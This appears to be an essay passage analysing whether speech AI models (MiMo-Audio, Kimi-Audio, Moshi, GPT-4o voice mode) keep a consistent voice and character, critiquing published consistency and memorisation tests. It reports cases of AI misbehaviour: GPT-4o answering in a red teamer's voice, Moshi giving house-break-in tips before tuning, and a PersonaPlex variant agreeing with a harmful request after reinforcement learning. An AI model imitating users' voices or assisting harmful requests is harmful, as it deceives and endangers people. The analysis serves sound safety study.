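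Xiaomi started from a text model it had already trained and added audio in two stages. In the first (2.6 trillion tokens), the model received speech but only had to predict text, so it learned to understand speech without producing any. In the second (5 trillion tokens), it also had to predict the audio codes. The training objective weighted text tokens at 100 and the eight audio codebooks from 12 down to 1, so errors in the finest acoustic detail counted least. Sugiura and colleagues had found that weighting semantic tokens heavily lowers speaker similarity. Xiaomi's weighting could have a similar effect, but the company did not report testing this.

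Although it is a base model, MiMo-Audio-7B-Base is less of a pure predictor of sound than AudioLM. Continuing recordings was only one of seven tasks in the second stage, which also included speech recognition, text-to-speech, and speech that had to match a written instruction. The model therefore had some training in producing voices on request before post-training began. Even when it continues a recording, it alternates five text tokens with five patches of sound until the text is complete. Five patches last 0.8 seconds, while five tokens of English text usually cover more than a second of speech, so the text runs slightly ahead of the sound.

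### What the base model continues

The base model continues a short recording in the same style. Xiaomi's examples include talk shows, lectures, poetry recitals, singing, dialect speech and commentary on live-streamed games. In the talk shows, the model adds audience cheers at suitable moments, and in the game commentary it varies its volume and sometimes stutters. Xiaomi also reports that the model has continued debates between two people while keeping their viewpoints consistent.

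The debates are the most interesting case for a study of identity. To continue one, the model has to maintain two voices and two sets of opinions, and match each opinion to the right voice. This involves character as well as timbre, and a general predictor of speakers should be able to do it. A voice assistant needs a similar ability, because a conversation with a user also has two parties and the model must speak for only one of them.

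However, the evidence for all of this is a demonstration page where Xiaomi published two recordings for each genre. Xiaomi did not score the continuations for speaker similarity, so the recordings show that the model can hold a voice, but not how often it fails or how long it can do so. Borsos and colleagues tested AudioLM with both a classifier and human listeners, so the evidence on this point is better for that older and much smaller model.

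Most of the figures Xiaomi published for the base model measure knowledge. The company built a spoken version of a general-knowledge test, with 8,549 questions from 34 subjects. The base model scored 69.1 when both question and answer were spoken and 72.5 when both were written. This shows that it loses little knowledge by speaking, but the test doesn't measure which voice it answers in.

### Voice conversion from sixteen examples

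Xiaomi automatically scored the model's voice conversion, its ability to repeat what one person said in another person's voice. According to *MiMo-Audio*, the training data did not include this task, so the model has to learn it from examples in its context, without any change to its weights.

1. The researchers take a recording of speaker A and a recording of speaker B, both saying the same words.
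2. They place 16 such pairs in the context, each with A followed by B.
3. They add one more recording of A, with words that none of the pairs contained.
4. The model continues. A correct continuation has the new words in B's timbre.

Zhu and colleagues had already used a base model for voice conversion in 2024. They put the semantic tokens of the target sentence and the acoustic tokens of the desired voice into the context, and the model generated acoustic tokens to fit both. To keep the output stable, they also had to insert a tenth of a second of silence between the prompt's semantic tokens and the target's. Their method depends on a codec that separates words from voice, whereas MiMo-Audio receives ordinary recordings and has to infer from the pairs that the words stay the same and the speaker changes.

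Voice conversion also provides some evidence about what base models represent. A network that only continued the last half-second of sound would fail at this task, because the context ends in A's voice and the output should be in B's. To succeed, the model must keep information about B while A is speaking and then use it, though this doesn't prove that it represents B as a person.

Similar set-ups change the manner of speaking. In one, each pair has the same speaker saying the same words with two different emotions, and the model should change the emotion of a new sentence without changing the timbre. In another, the pairs differ in speed. If these conversions work reliably, the base model can vary manner and voice independently. Xiaomi's only evidence for them is demonstrations, such as converting a normal voice to a whisper and a happy voice to a sad one.

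The model could barely convert voices until it had trained on about 0.7 trillion tokens. Its performance then rose steeply before levelling off. Its spoken answers to general-knowledge questions and its speech-to-speech translation improved at about the same point. Xiaomi compares this to a phase transition and argues that the model had acquired a competence in speech that these tasks share.

The joint improvement could instead just mark the point at which the patch decoder, the part of the model that writes audio codes, became usable. The count of 0.7 trillion tokens probably starts with the second stage, since the first stage used 2.6 trillion and did not train the patch decoder. The decoder was therefore new when the second stage began. Until it could produce intelligible speech, the model would have scored near zero on every test that required spoken output, whatever the rest of the network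 had learned. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking, for example, whether the language model's internal activity represented speaker B before the model could produce B's voice.

Voice conversion also shows how an assistant could keep a voice without having one of its own. The context alternates between voices A and B, as a conversation alternates between user and assistant. Even if post-training taught it no default voice, a model that can do this task could, after a few turns, answer in the voice of the assistant's earlier turns, relying only on the conversation so far.

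### From base model to assistant

Xiaomi's post-training used 100 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the 7.6 trillion in the two pretraining stages. Its batches were an eighth of the size, so this works out to about 48,000 weight updates, compared with about 450,000 in pretraining. The language model's peak learning rate was a third of its pretraining value. Post-training updated every part of the model, including the patch decoder. Supervised training of this size could probably establish a default voice if the data contained one.

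Two of the six tasks in the data are relevant to the assistant's voice. For one, speech generation, Xiaomi took good recordings from the pretraining data, attached written descriptions of how they sounded, and trained the model to produce speech that matched a description. This training encourages the model to take on whatever voice the instruction asks for.

For spoken dialogue, Xiaomi rewrote written conversations in a range of conversational styles and converted them to speech with MiMo-TTS, a text-to-speech system it had trained on over 7 million hours of audio. MiMo-TTS copies the voice in a short sample recording, and Xiaomi drew these samples at random from a library of many timbres.

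In that description, Xiaomi does not state whether the random voices were for the users, the assistant or both, or whether it drew a voice once per dialogue or again for each turn. The company was more explicit about one of its tests, a spoken version of the MultiChallenge benchmark, in which each speaker kept one voice throughout a conversation, chosen from a pool of 250.

Users and developers can supply the assistant's voice themselves. The chat template for *MiMo-Audio*, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects, allows the system message to contain audio as well as text. In vLLM's *MiMo-Audio Offline Inference*, a guide to running the model with that open-source software, the example of a multi-turn spoken dialogue starts from a file of prompt speech. Xiaomi's own chat demonstration has one menu of preset voices and another of response styles, and changing either requires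 starting a new conversation. This suggests that Xiaomi treated the assistant's voice as a setting and did not try to give the model a single voice of its own.

Xiaomi lists several weaknesses of MiMo-Audio-Instruct in dialogue, including "timbre discontinuities", unstable audio quality, mispronunciations and "inconsistent compliance with system prompts". It also reports unstable control over style. These problems affect the assistant's voice and manner, and possibly its character, since developers often use system prompts to define an assistant's role. Xiaomi does not report how often they occur.

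Its benchmarks could not have detected most of these faults. For spoken answers, a speech recogniser transcribed the audio and a text model graded the transcript. An assistant that changed voice in every sentence would have received full marks if the words were right. On a test of speaking single utterances in a described style, MiMo-Audio-Instruct scored 70.5 for Chinese, compared with 51.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts. So the model can usually adopt a requested style for one utterance, but it seems to have difficulty keeping that style throughout a conversation.

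### Do many training voices leave no settled voice?

A calculation shows that a model trained on assistant lines in thousands of random voices would not necessarily switch between voices if each training dialogue used one voice for the assistant from beginning to end. In that case, the random voices alone would not explain the discontinuities.

Suppose, for illustration, that the library holds 10,000 voices and that half a second of audio fits the right one 10,000 times better than any other, the same factor as in the earlier example of a slip. Before the assistant has spoken, each voice has a probability of 0.01%. After half a second, the probability of the right voice is

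10,000 / (10,000 + 9,999) ≈ 50%

After a full second, the factor is 100 million and the probability is 99.99%. Without a voice prompt, a model trained this way would start each conversation in an unpredictable voice and then keep it. We should therefore expect the variety of training voices to make the voice differ between conversations, but not to make it change partway through one.

MiMo-Audio's base model learned from far more speakers than any library of sample recordings is likely to contain, yet in Xiaomi's demonstrations it continues in the voice it was given. Training on many voices therefore cannot be enough on its own to make a model drift away from that voice.

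The missing details about the data could change this conclusion. If Xiaomi picked a new random voice for each assistant turn, the model would have learned to change speaker between turns, and the discontinuities would reproduce its training data. If only the users had random voices, the assistant may have had a consistent voice, and the inference would start from a false premise.

Variety in the training voices could still make slips harder to correct. An assistant trained in one voice has learned to strongly predict that voice, which can help it recover after a half-second slip. With many training voices, the assistant can rely only on the context, which now includes the slip. On this account, variety makes a break more likely to last but doesn't cause it. We can't tell from Xiaomi's word "discontinuities" whether the old voice comes back. The word could even refer to brief jumps in sound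 quality that no listener would take for another person.

Several other explanations are at least as plausible. The dialogues were synthetic, so any flaws in MiMo-TTS's voices would have passed into the assistant's training. Xiaomi also asked for expressive speech in many styles, and a model may shift timbre when it only needs to shift emotion. The architecture may also contribute, since the patch decoder restarts every 160 milliseconds and a small error in the language model's vector can alter the voice at once. The base model has the same architecture, so this cannot explain why the assistant would be less stable than the base model. But nobody has shown that the assistant is less stable. Xiaomi reported the assistant's faults from dialogue and the base model's successes from selected continuations.

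Xiaomi proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy but had not yet applied it to this model. There is good reason to expect some benefit, because in supervised training the model always predicts the next patch from a flawless history, whereas in a real conversation the history includes its own output and any small errors in it. Reinforcement learning trains the model on replies it generated itself and can penalise those in which the voice breaks, but only if the reward takes account of the voice. A reward computed from transcripts would miss these breaks, as Xiaomi's dialogue benchmarks do.

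### A comparison with Kimi-Audio

For comparison, *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes an assistant that Moonshot AI's Kimi team trained to speak in one voice but many styles. The team pretrained the model on over 13 million hours of audio, then fine-tuned it with synthetic conversations. The users' side of these conversations drew on more than 125,000 timbres. The assistant's side used a single voice actor, whom the team recorded in a studio in more than 20 styles and emotions, each at five levels of intensity. The actor could not perform every style and accent, so the team built a voice-conversion system to transfer other people's performances into the actor's timbre.

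Comparing MiMo-Audio, which has many assistant voices, with Kimi-Audio, which has one, doesn't isolate the effect of the number of voices, because the models also differ in where the voice comes from. Kimi-Audio's language model receives detailed acoustic information about the user but produces only text and semantic tokens, which, like GLM-4-Voice's, keep very little of a speaker's timbre. A separate component, the detokenizer, turns the semantic tokens into sound. The Kimi team pretrained the detokenizer on about a million hours of varied speech and then fine-tuned it on recordings of the one actor.

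| | MiMo-Audio-Instruct | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining audio | Over 100 million hours | Over 13 million hours |
| What the language model sends towards the loudspeaker | A vector for each patch, which must carry the full detail of a voice | Semantic tokens, with little trace of a speaker |
| Voices in the dialogue data | Drawn at random from a large library; Xiaomi does not specify for whom | Over 125,000 for users, one actor for the assistant |
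| What settles the timbre | The language model's prediction, guided by the context and any voice prompt | Mainly a detokenizer fine-tuned on the actor |

So even if Kimi-Audio's voice never changed, its single-voice training data might not be the reason. The detokenizer would still tend to produce the actor's voice even if the language model failed to track who was speaking. The lack of reinforcement learning is also a weaker explanation than it first seems, because the Kimi team's recipe for the dialogue model ends with supervised fine-tuning too.

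Other models are less useful for the comparison. Step-Audio 2 mini also has a base version and an assistant version, but the scores *MiMo-Audio* reports for them measure knowledge, recognition and answer quality. In Xiaomi's later speech models, voice is even more of a product setting. The company's documentation for MiMo-V2-TTS shows that developers choose the voice with a line in the request, such as "default_en". Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-TTS Series* has separate models for stock voices, voices designed from a written description, and copies of real voices. These systems speak text written by someone else, so they cannot show whether an assistant's voice and character stay together.

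### What a proper test would look like

Several methods published in 2026 for other systems would also suit MiMo-Audio. *SpeakerSleuth*, by its own account the first benchmark for speaker consistency over several turns, tests judges rather than assistants. But it explains that ordinary tests miss inconsistency because each utterance can sound natural alone and still clash with the rest of the dialogue.

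The most suitable measure comes from *SpokenUS* (2026), a study of simulated users that talk to assistants. *SpokenUS* computes speaker similarity between the first turn and each later one, and between each turn and the one before. Together, the two scores distinguish different failures. If a voice drifts slowly, neighbouring turns remain similar while similarity to the first turn declines. If it jumps to another speaker and stays there, the score for neighbouring turns drops once and recovers, but the score against the first turn remains low. If it returns to the original speaker, both scores recover. The difference between staying and returning matters most for the two views of the assistant, but it can't be determined from Xiaomi's description.

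Comparing every turn with the first can mislead, since the first may be unusual. *SceneTTS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for dubbing drama, avoids this by grouping all of a character's utterances by speaker embedding and taking the largest group as the dominant voice. It then scores how tightly the utterances cluster around that voice and identifies the turns that differ from it. This would work well for an assistant that has no official reference voice.

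Any such test also needs recordings of real people for comparison. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) cut long utterances into two-second pieces and compared each piece with a reference recording. Similarity declined over the utterance for every synthetic system, but also for the human recordings, so part of the apparent drift comes from the method. A fall in MiMo-Audio's scores would be evidence of an unstable voice only if it were steeper than the fall for a person talking for equally long.

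These measures would make a controlled experiment straightforward to design. Researchers could fine-tune three copies of MiMo-Audio-7B-Base on the same written dialogues, giving the assistant one voice throughout, a new voice for each dialogue, or a new voice for each turn. If variety itself causes the breaks, the copy trained with a new voice per dialogue should be clearly less steady within a conversation than the copy trained with one voice. If it keeps its voice within conversations and changes only between them, the more likely causes would be the per-turn data, the synthetic speech or the decoder. Running the copies without a voice prompt would show whether any had acquired a default voice. Adding a stretch of another voice to the assistant's earlier turns would show whether the model could return to its default.

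## Moshi: instruction training in one actor's voice

Moshi, which Kyutai released in 2024, learned from millions of hours of other people's speech and was then trained as an assistant in one actor's voice. Kimi-Audio's developers also used one actor, but a separate component of their system supplies most of the timbre. Moshi's language model predicts the acoustic tokens itself, so any consistency in its voice comes from the language model. Défossez and colleagues measured that consistency, which Xiaomi did not do for MiMo-Audio.

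### Four stages of training

Moshi started as Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters. Kyutai then trained it on audio in four stages, which differ in whose speech the model had to produce.

Pretraining used 7 million hours of recordings, mostly in English. Each recording was a single stream with all its speakers mixed together, and the transcript combined everyone's words. A model trained this way predicts the speech of whoever talks next and has no role of its own in the conversation.

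Kyutai then ran the same recordings through a diarisation program, which works out who speaks when. For each recording, Kyutai chose one speaker at random and put that person's speech in a main stream, which later became Moshi's, and everything else in a second stream. This separation was crude because the two streams never overlapped and each was completely silent whenever its speaker stopped.

Kyutai used the Fisher collection to teach the model how people take turns in conversation. The collection contains 2,000 hours of telephone calls between randomly paired people, with each caller on a separate channel. Kyutai again picked one of the two callers at random as the main speaker.

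Only the last stage of training gave Moshi its own voice. Helium generated scripts of conversations between Moshi and a user called Blake, and a text-to-speech system turned them into more than 20,000 hours of dialogue. Moshi's lines were always in the actor's voice, while the user had a new random voice in each conversation.

| Stage | Main stream | Other stream | Audio processed (steps × batch size) |
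|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Everyone, in a single stream | None | 8 to 16 million hours |
| Separated recordings | One speaker, chosen at random | Everyone else | 720,000 to 800,000 hours |
| Telephone calls | One caller, chosen at random | The other caller | About 6,700 hours |
| Instruction tuning | The actor | Random voices | About 81,000 hours |

The ranges depend on whether the published step counts include batches of pure text. Either way, the actor's voice was in at most about 1% of the audio the model processed. Before training on that voice began, the main stream could contain any speaker.

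The last training stage gave Moshi a single voice that could speak in many styles. The actor recorded monologues in more than 70 styles, and the full list used in training has 92 entries, including sarcastic, whispering, pirate and drill sergeant. In some scripts the user asks for a particular style. For example, the user tells Moshi to pretend to be an annoyed detective who hates small talk, and Moshi complains about the small talk. Other scripts established a default character by having Moshi describe itself and Kyutai, correct false assumptions, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Beijing, and refuse unethical requests.

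In its release announcement, Kyutai wrote that keeping the voice constant helped in "making sure Moshi stays in character". This treats voice and character as one thing, but the training data used the same voice for the assistant, the detective and the pirate. *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) made use of this flexibility by connecting two copies of Moshi and playing them a recorded prompt so that one would act as a receptionist and the other as a customer arranging a medical appointment. The customer is not an assistant, but the study was about timing, so it is not good evidence of how firmly a copy keeps such a role.

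The choice of voice also seems to have little effect on the rest of the model. Kyutai released two artificial voices, one male and one female, instead of the actor's. A version with a synthetic voice scored 48.7 on a general-knowledge test, compared with 49.7 for the version with the actor's voice.

### Two streams in one network

For every 80-millisecond frame, Moshi's network predicts 17 tokens in a fixed order. The first is a text token for what Moshi is saying, the next eight are codes for Moshi's audio, and the last eight are codes for the user's audio. In a live conversation, the software replaces the predictions for the user with the user's real audio. The network still learned to predict the user's speech, and the training objective penalised errors on it as heavily as errors on Moshi's.

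The network can therefore generate the other speaker too. Défossez and colleagues gave it 1,000 ten-second openings from the Fisher calls and let it continue both sides. At one of the three levels of randomness they tried, the amounts of speech, pausing and overlap were close to those in real calls.

The thin-mask view is correct about one part of Moshi, since the general predictor of speakers is still there and the design requires it. But the two streams remove much of the guessing about who talks next, because whatever appears in the main stream is Moshi's by definition. The streams cannot determine how Moshi sounds. Until the last stage, the main stream had carried thousands of different voices, so instruction tuning had to link it to one of them.

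The network has a plausible place to store this link. The large Temporal Transformer processes the conversation so far and produces one vector per frame. The small Depth Transformer turns that vector into the frame's audio codes one at a time, and many of its weights are specific to one of the 17 positions. The weights that produce Moshi's acoustic codes are therefore partly separate from those that predict the user's. Fine-tuning could adapt the first set to the actor and leave the second able to predict anyone. Moshi's voice would then be closer to a lasting default speaker than to a guess from context, but Défossez and colleagues did not examine where the voice is stored.

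The training objective gave the voice little weight. An error on a semantic token counted 100 times as much as one on an acoustic token, so Moshi's seven acoustic codebooks together accounted for about 3% of the weight on audio. Such a weighting made Sugiura and colleagues' model worse at copying unfamiliar voices, but learning one voice from thousands of hours of examples is far easier, which may be why Kyutai could use it.

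### Training with echo

When Moshi's speech plays through a loudspeaker, the user's microphone picks it up and sends it back in the user's stream. An unprepared model might treat this echo as a person who sounds exactly like Moshi and repeats its words.

Kyutai therefore mixed an echo of Moshi's speech into the user's stream during instruction tuning, at no more than a fifth of its original amplitude and with a delay of 100 to 500 milliseconds. It applied this echo, along with simulated reverberation, in 30% of cases. Moshi's lines in the script stayed the same, so the model could learn not to answer its own delayed voice. Other changes to the user's stream, such as background noise and random volume, prepared the model for poor recording conditions.

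Training often included Moshi's voice in the user's stream, which prepared the model to hear itself, but instruction tuning never included the user's voice in Moshi's stream. This stage therefore contained no example of how to continue if the model began to answer in the user's voice. The model's preparation for hearing itself doesn't show how it would recover from that mistake.

### The consistency test

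Défossez and colleagues used a four-step test to check whether Moshi would start to imitate the user, which they considered a safety risk.

1. They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and another synthetic speaker.
2. They computed a speaker embedding for each segment of Moshi's speech, using a verification model based on WavLM.
3. They compared each embedding with two references: Moshi's first segment in the conversation and the other speaker's first segment.
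4. They left out segments that began in the first 15 seconds, so as not to compare Moshi's reference with itself.

Moshi's speech was closer to its own reference in 10,249 segments (98.7%) and closer to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3%). Consistency did not decline with time. It was 98.4% for segments that began between 20 and 25 seconds into the conversation, and between 99.1% and 99.3% in each five-second period from 25 to 45 seconds.

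The share of segments in the wrong voice fell from 1.6% in the earliest period to 0.7% in the last. If slips lasted for the rest of the conversation, that share should have grown as more conversations went wrong. Some of the early mismatches must therefore have been temporary, unless they were measurement errors or the affected conversations contributed fewer segments later. This is mild evidence against the thin-mask prediction that slips persist, but it rests on about 33 mismatches in the earliest period and 14 in the last.

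The researchers conclude that using one voice in instruction tuning is enough to ensure "almost surely" that Moshi uses no other. The result does not support such a strong claim. They did not test a version of Moshi trained with many assistant voices, so we can't tell how much the single voice contributed. A base model can also keep the voice it starts with, as AudioLM did without any assistant training.

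The choice of reference adds to this problem, because Défossez and colleagues compared Moshi's voice with its own opening words rather than with the actor's recordings. Moshi would have received a perfect score for a conversation held entirely in a stranger's voice. The test therefore measures whether Moshi keeps the same voice throughout a conversation, which is expected under both views, and not whether it always starts with the same one.

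### What the test could miss

The measure is relative, so Moshi passes whenever its speech is closer to its own reference than to its partner's. A segment that scored 0.40 against Moshi's reference and 0.35 against the partner's would count as consistent, even if two different people would typically score 0.40. A slow drift towards a third voice could go unnoticed for the same reason.

A later experiment with another model shows that this can happen. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) describes using fine-tuning to add new voices to Qwen3-Omni, a speech model from Alibaba. The voices stayed consistent when the model answered text questions, but when it answered spoken English questions, one voice's similarity to its usual sound fell from 0.995 to 0.81. The voice had moved towards another of the newly trained speakers, not towards the person asking. A test that only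 compared the assistant's voice with the user's might have missed the change.

Verification models also make mistakes, and Défossez and colleagues give no error rate for theirs on this material. Carbonneau and colleagues found that such models are sensitive to the length of a recording, and conversations contain many short replies. The Qwen3-Omni experiment also used a verification model based on WavLM, which could barely separate two of the voices. Some of the 133 mismatches may therefore be errors, perhaps in conversations where the partner sounded like Moshi. A simple control would run the same test on the Fisher calls, where no caller turns into the other. If 1% of human segments also failed, most of Moshi's 1.3% could be verification errors.

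The test conditions were also easy. Moshi's partner was synthetic, so the test did not include the range of accents, rooms and microphones that real users bring. Nobody tried to make Moshi change its voice, for example by asking it to copy the user or playing it a long recording of someone with a distinctive voice. This omission matters more than the exact percentage, because the first of the situations that distinguish the two views is a user talking at length in a distinctive voice.

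Almost all the evidence comes from the first 45 seconds. The five periods contain 10,051 of the 10,382 segments and, judging by their rounded percentages, about 97 of the 133 mismatches. That leaves about 36 mismatches in the other 331 segments, a rate of roughly 11%. Those segments began either between 15 and 20 seconds or after 45 seconds, and the published figures do not separate the two groups. If they came early, Moshi's voice may take a while to settle, which would fit the slightly lower consistency at 20 to 25 seconds. If they came late, the voice became much less reliable just after the period for which Défossez and colleagues report stability.

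*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) played 40 long recorded conversations to Moshi. The unmodified model produced gibberish and lapsed into silence in all 40, and got stuck in repetition in 26. These are failures of speech rather than identity, since a model can babble in a constant voice, but they show that stability over 45 seconds is little evidence of stability over 20 minutes. The periods in the original test also end long before Moshi's four-minute context runs out, so they don't test whether the model can keep its voice once it has lost access to its opening words.

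*Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) tests Moshi and three other models with a more suitable design. A simulated user responds to what the model says, and the researchers compare the model's later speech with its voice in the first minute. The similarity score is for the voice itself, so drift towards a third speaker lowers it.

### From segments to conversations

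A failure rate of 1.3% per segment sounds low, but a conversation has many segments. Suppose that each of Moshi's segments had a 1.3% chance of being in the wrong voice, whatever happened in the others. The probability of at least one slip in a conversation with 50 segments would be

1 − (1 − 0.013)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.48

So about 48% of such conversations would contain a slip. With ten segments, the figure would be about 12%.

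The slips are probably not independent, because a slip that enters the context makes another more likely. This would concentrate them in fewer conversations. If they came in runs of five, for example, a new run would begin at about 0.26% of segments, and about 12% of 50-segment conversations would contain one. If every conversation were either entirely right or entirely wrong, only 1.3% would be affected. Verification errors would also cluster if they occurred mostly with partners who resembled Moshi.

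The rate may not be constant. After the first 25 seconds it was about 0.8%, and at that rate the 48% would fall to about 33%. A conversation with 50 segments would also probably last several minutes, much longer than the researchers tested.

A user might not notice one odd "yeah" in every second conversation, but would be alarmed to hear five sentences in their own voice. The difference also matters for choosing between the two views of the assistant. Défossez and colleagues could have distinguished isolated slips from long runs by reporting how often one mismatched segment followed another, but they published only totals.

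### A recording the model had memorised

Another safety test shows more directly what may remain from pretraining. A speech model trained on the same recording many times can reproduce it, including the speaker's pitch and tone and any background music. Défossez and colleagues chose the most frequently repeated segment in their training data that was long enough to test, which lasted 16 seconds. They counted how often different versions of the model reproduced it exactly.

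With no prompt, the pretrained model reproduced the recording in 0.13% to 0.19% of samples at ordinary levels of randomness. When given the first three seconds, it completed the recording 98.4% of the time, or 100% of the time if it always chose the most likely token. Removing frequently repeated segments from the training data reduced the rate to zero, even with the prompt.

Fine-tuning for conversation also appeared to solve the problem, since the fine-tuned model did not reproduce the recording in any of 1,000 samples. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the prompt included the recording's opening. Given the opening, a model that still had the recording memorized would complete it in nearly every sample. Without the opening, at a rate of 0.19%, it would produce only about two copies in 1,000 samples, with about a 15% chance of producing none.

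The fine-tuned model might also fail to reproduce the recording because the format changed. The model memorised the recording as a single stream containing all speakers, but after fine-tuning it works with separate streams for itself and the user, so it may never receive the original cue. Similarly, text assistants can continue a bare request as a base model would when the usual chat markers are missing. An equivalent test for Moshi would present the recording's opening in the original single-stream format.

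Défossez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning "could potentially be over-ridden" and may not be enough to prevent such copying, though they do not report trying to override it. A model cannot learn a recording that is absent from its training data, but fine-tuning may only make a recording it has already learned very unlikely to come out. The same could be true of the other voices from pretraining, which would fit the thin-mask view, on which earlier speakers should remain easy to bring back. *PersonaPlex* (2026) later showed that further training can give Moshi's architecture replaceable voices.

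### Later training of Moshi

Researchers have trained Moshi further since its release, mainly to improve its answers and its timing. This training could also have changed its voice, but they mostly haven't measured whether it did.

In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (2025), Wu, Mazaré and colleagues used preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. They collected live conversations with Moshi, had a text model find the bad replies and write better ones, and synthesised these in Moshi's voice. The tuning changed Moshi's character in a way its developers wanted, making it safer and more accurate. For example, the original offered tips to a user who wanted to break into a house, while the tuned version refused.

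Wu and colleagues computed the training objective from text tokens only, because including audio tokens made training unstable and lowered question-answering scores. Training on the same data also worked for a version of Moshi with a slightly different female voice, although that version's replies became several times longer. In early experiments with a very different voice, training could fail altogether. They suggest that the model predicts its words partly from the sound of its earlier speech, so an unfamiliar voice in the context makes those predictions worse.

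If that explanation is right, voice and character are less separate in Moshi than the scripts suggest. The model would determine what to say partly from the voice in the main stream, so a slip in voice might also change the content of the reply. However, Wu and colleagues give no figures for the failed runs, and a mismatch in sound could disrupt training for reasons unrelated to character.

In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) later applied reinforcement learning to Moshi and PersonaPlex. They took short clips of human conversation, had the model generate several responses to each, and increased the probability of the responses with above-average rewards. The rewards covered four skills: staying silent while a user hesitates, answering promptly, giving brief signals of attention such as "mm-hm", and dealing with interruptions.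 A text model also graded transcripts of the replies. Moshi's average delay after an interruption fell from 1.38 seconds to less than half a second.

Ohashi and colleagues did not measure voice consistency. They used UTMOSv2, a program that predicts how listeners would rate the quality of a recording. Moshi's average score changed little, from 2.56 before training to 2.58 or 2.64 afterwards, depending on the data, but a clean recording of a different person could score just as well. The rewards didn't measure voice consistency either, because they depended on when the model spoke and what the transcript contained.

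There are reasons to expect such training to preserve the voice. Ohashi and colleagues also computed their objective from text tokens. In Moshi, the text token comes straight from the Temporal Transformer, so training on it does not directly change the Depth Transformer, which produces the acoustic codes. The voice can change only if the vector that the Depth Transformer receives changes. Ohashi and colleagues also penalised the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. But such training can affect the sound. When Wu and colleagues used only pairs of replies that differed in content, the model sometimes produced noise during silences.

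The assistant's character changed in one experiment. After reinforcement learning on the Fisher calls, PersonaPlex's average score for handling dangerous requests fell from 3.26 to 3.00 out of 5. In one example, it responded to a harmful request with "Yeah" and other short signals of agreement, like a friendly caller. Its score did not fall after training on a different collection of conversations, and neither version of Moshi got worse. The training did not reward agreement with harmful requests, so the model seems to have picked up some of the callers' conduct as well as their timing. This suggests that training can change an assistant's character more easily than its voice, although the evidence comes from one model and one dataset.

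*ASPIRin* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to improve Moshi's timing. According to Ohashi and colleagues, the trained model's replies after interruptions were slightly less relevant than the original Moshi's (rated 3.73 and 3.89, respectively).

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach with a model not based on Moshi. They trained its timing first, then froze everything except the part that generates speech and trained that part last. This last stage could repair any damage the first had done to the voice. Moshi's successors had no such final stage, so the 2024 model's 98.7% result cannot be assumed to hold for them. The original test would be easy to repeat on the new versions, ideally with recordings of the actor or the synthetic voice as the reference. The Qwen3-Omni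 experiment suggests including spoken questions from many users, since the voice there seemed stable until the questions were spoken in English.

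## GPT-4o's voice mode: when the assistant copied the user's voice

Kyutai looked for signs that Moshi would imitate its user and found few. OpenAI had already reported such imitation in GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. The *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, describes "rare instances" in which the model unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's.

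GPT-4o is a single network that takes in text, images and audio and produces audio, so no separate module sets its voice. OpenAI published much less about how it trained GPT-4o than Kyutai and Xiaomi did about their own models. Nearly everything known about the voice copying comes from a few paragraphs, one recording and some footnotes.

### What OpenAI reported

According to OpenAI's caption for the published recording, the model bursts out "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice that sounds like that of the red teamer testing it. Red teamers look for a model's faults. More than 100 from outside OpenAI, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024.

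OpenAI does not specify which version of the model made the recording. Testers used many, from early checkpoints with no safeguards to release candidates, and a recording from an early version would be weaker evidence about the finished assistant. But OpenAI called unintentional voice generation "a weakness of the model" when it published the system card, so later training had not removed the problem. The company did not publish how many cases it found or how many conversations it checked.

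In the recording, GPT-4o may have been giving the assistant's answer in the wrong voice, or it may have stopped answering and started to predict what the tester would say next. Only the second would mean that the model had lost the assistant's character as well as its voice. The word "continuing" in the caption fits the second explanation slightly better, but a caption is weak evidence. Transcripts of all such incidents would help to distinguish the two, since an answer usually differs in content from a user's next remark.

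### Explanations from the press and from OpenAI

Journalists offered a cause before OpenAI's own explanation was widely known. heise's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* reported that OpenAI gave no reason for the published case, and relayed the news site Ars Technica's suspicion that background noise was responsible. It compared the effect to prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in a model's input overrides its instructions. Tangermann, in *ChatGPT Went Rogue, Spoke In People's Voices Without Their Permission*, made the same comparison and suggested that noise may lead the model to treat the user's voice as relevant. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* described the incident without proposing a cause.

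The comparison with prompt injection is not very convincing. An injection works because the model follows an instruction in the input, and traffic noise and birdsong contain no instructions.

OpenAI explains only some of the slips, in a footnote to the web version of the card. It correlated them with short, often inaudible messages from the user, which people tend to produce in noisy places, such as when using voice mode hands-free while driving, or when they need to cough. It added that spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones, and that these turns are more often cut off or malformed. The published PDF lacks this footnote, so OpenAI may have added it later. OpenAI did not connect this explanation with the "No!" recording.

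So the journalists were probably right that noise plays a part, but it may matter mainly because it creates a user turn with almost no speech in it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), which presents the successor to Advanced Voice Mode, makes this more plausible. It explains that the older system used silence to decide when the user had finished, which meant that a short pause or some background noise could end the user's turn too early.

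If this happens in the middle of a sentence, the model receives only the first half and has to produce the next stretch of audio. An assistant should answer or ask the user to go on, but a general predictor of speech would continue the sentence in the same voice. Similarly, a cough gives the assistant nothing to answer, and the user will probably speak again. On this account, the slip is ordinary prediction reappearing when the context stops looking like a normal exchange, much as Claude continued a bare request for a poem as if it were part of a computer file.

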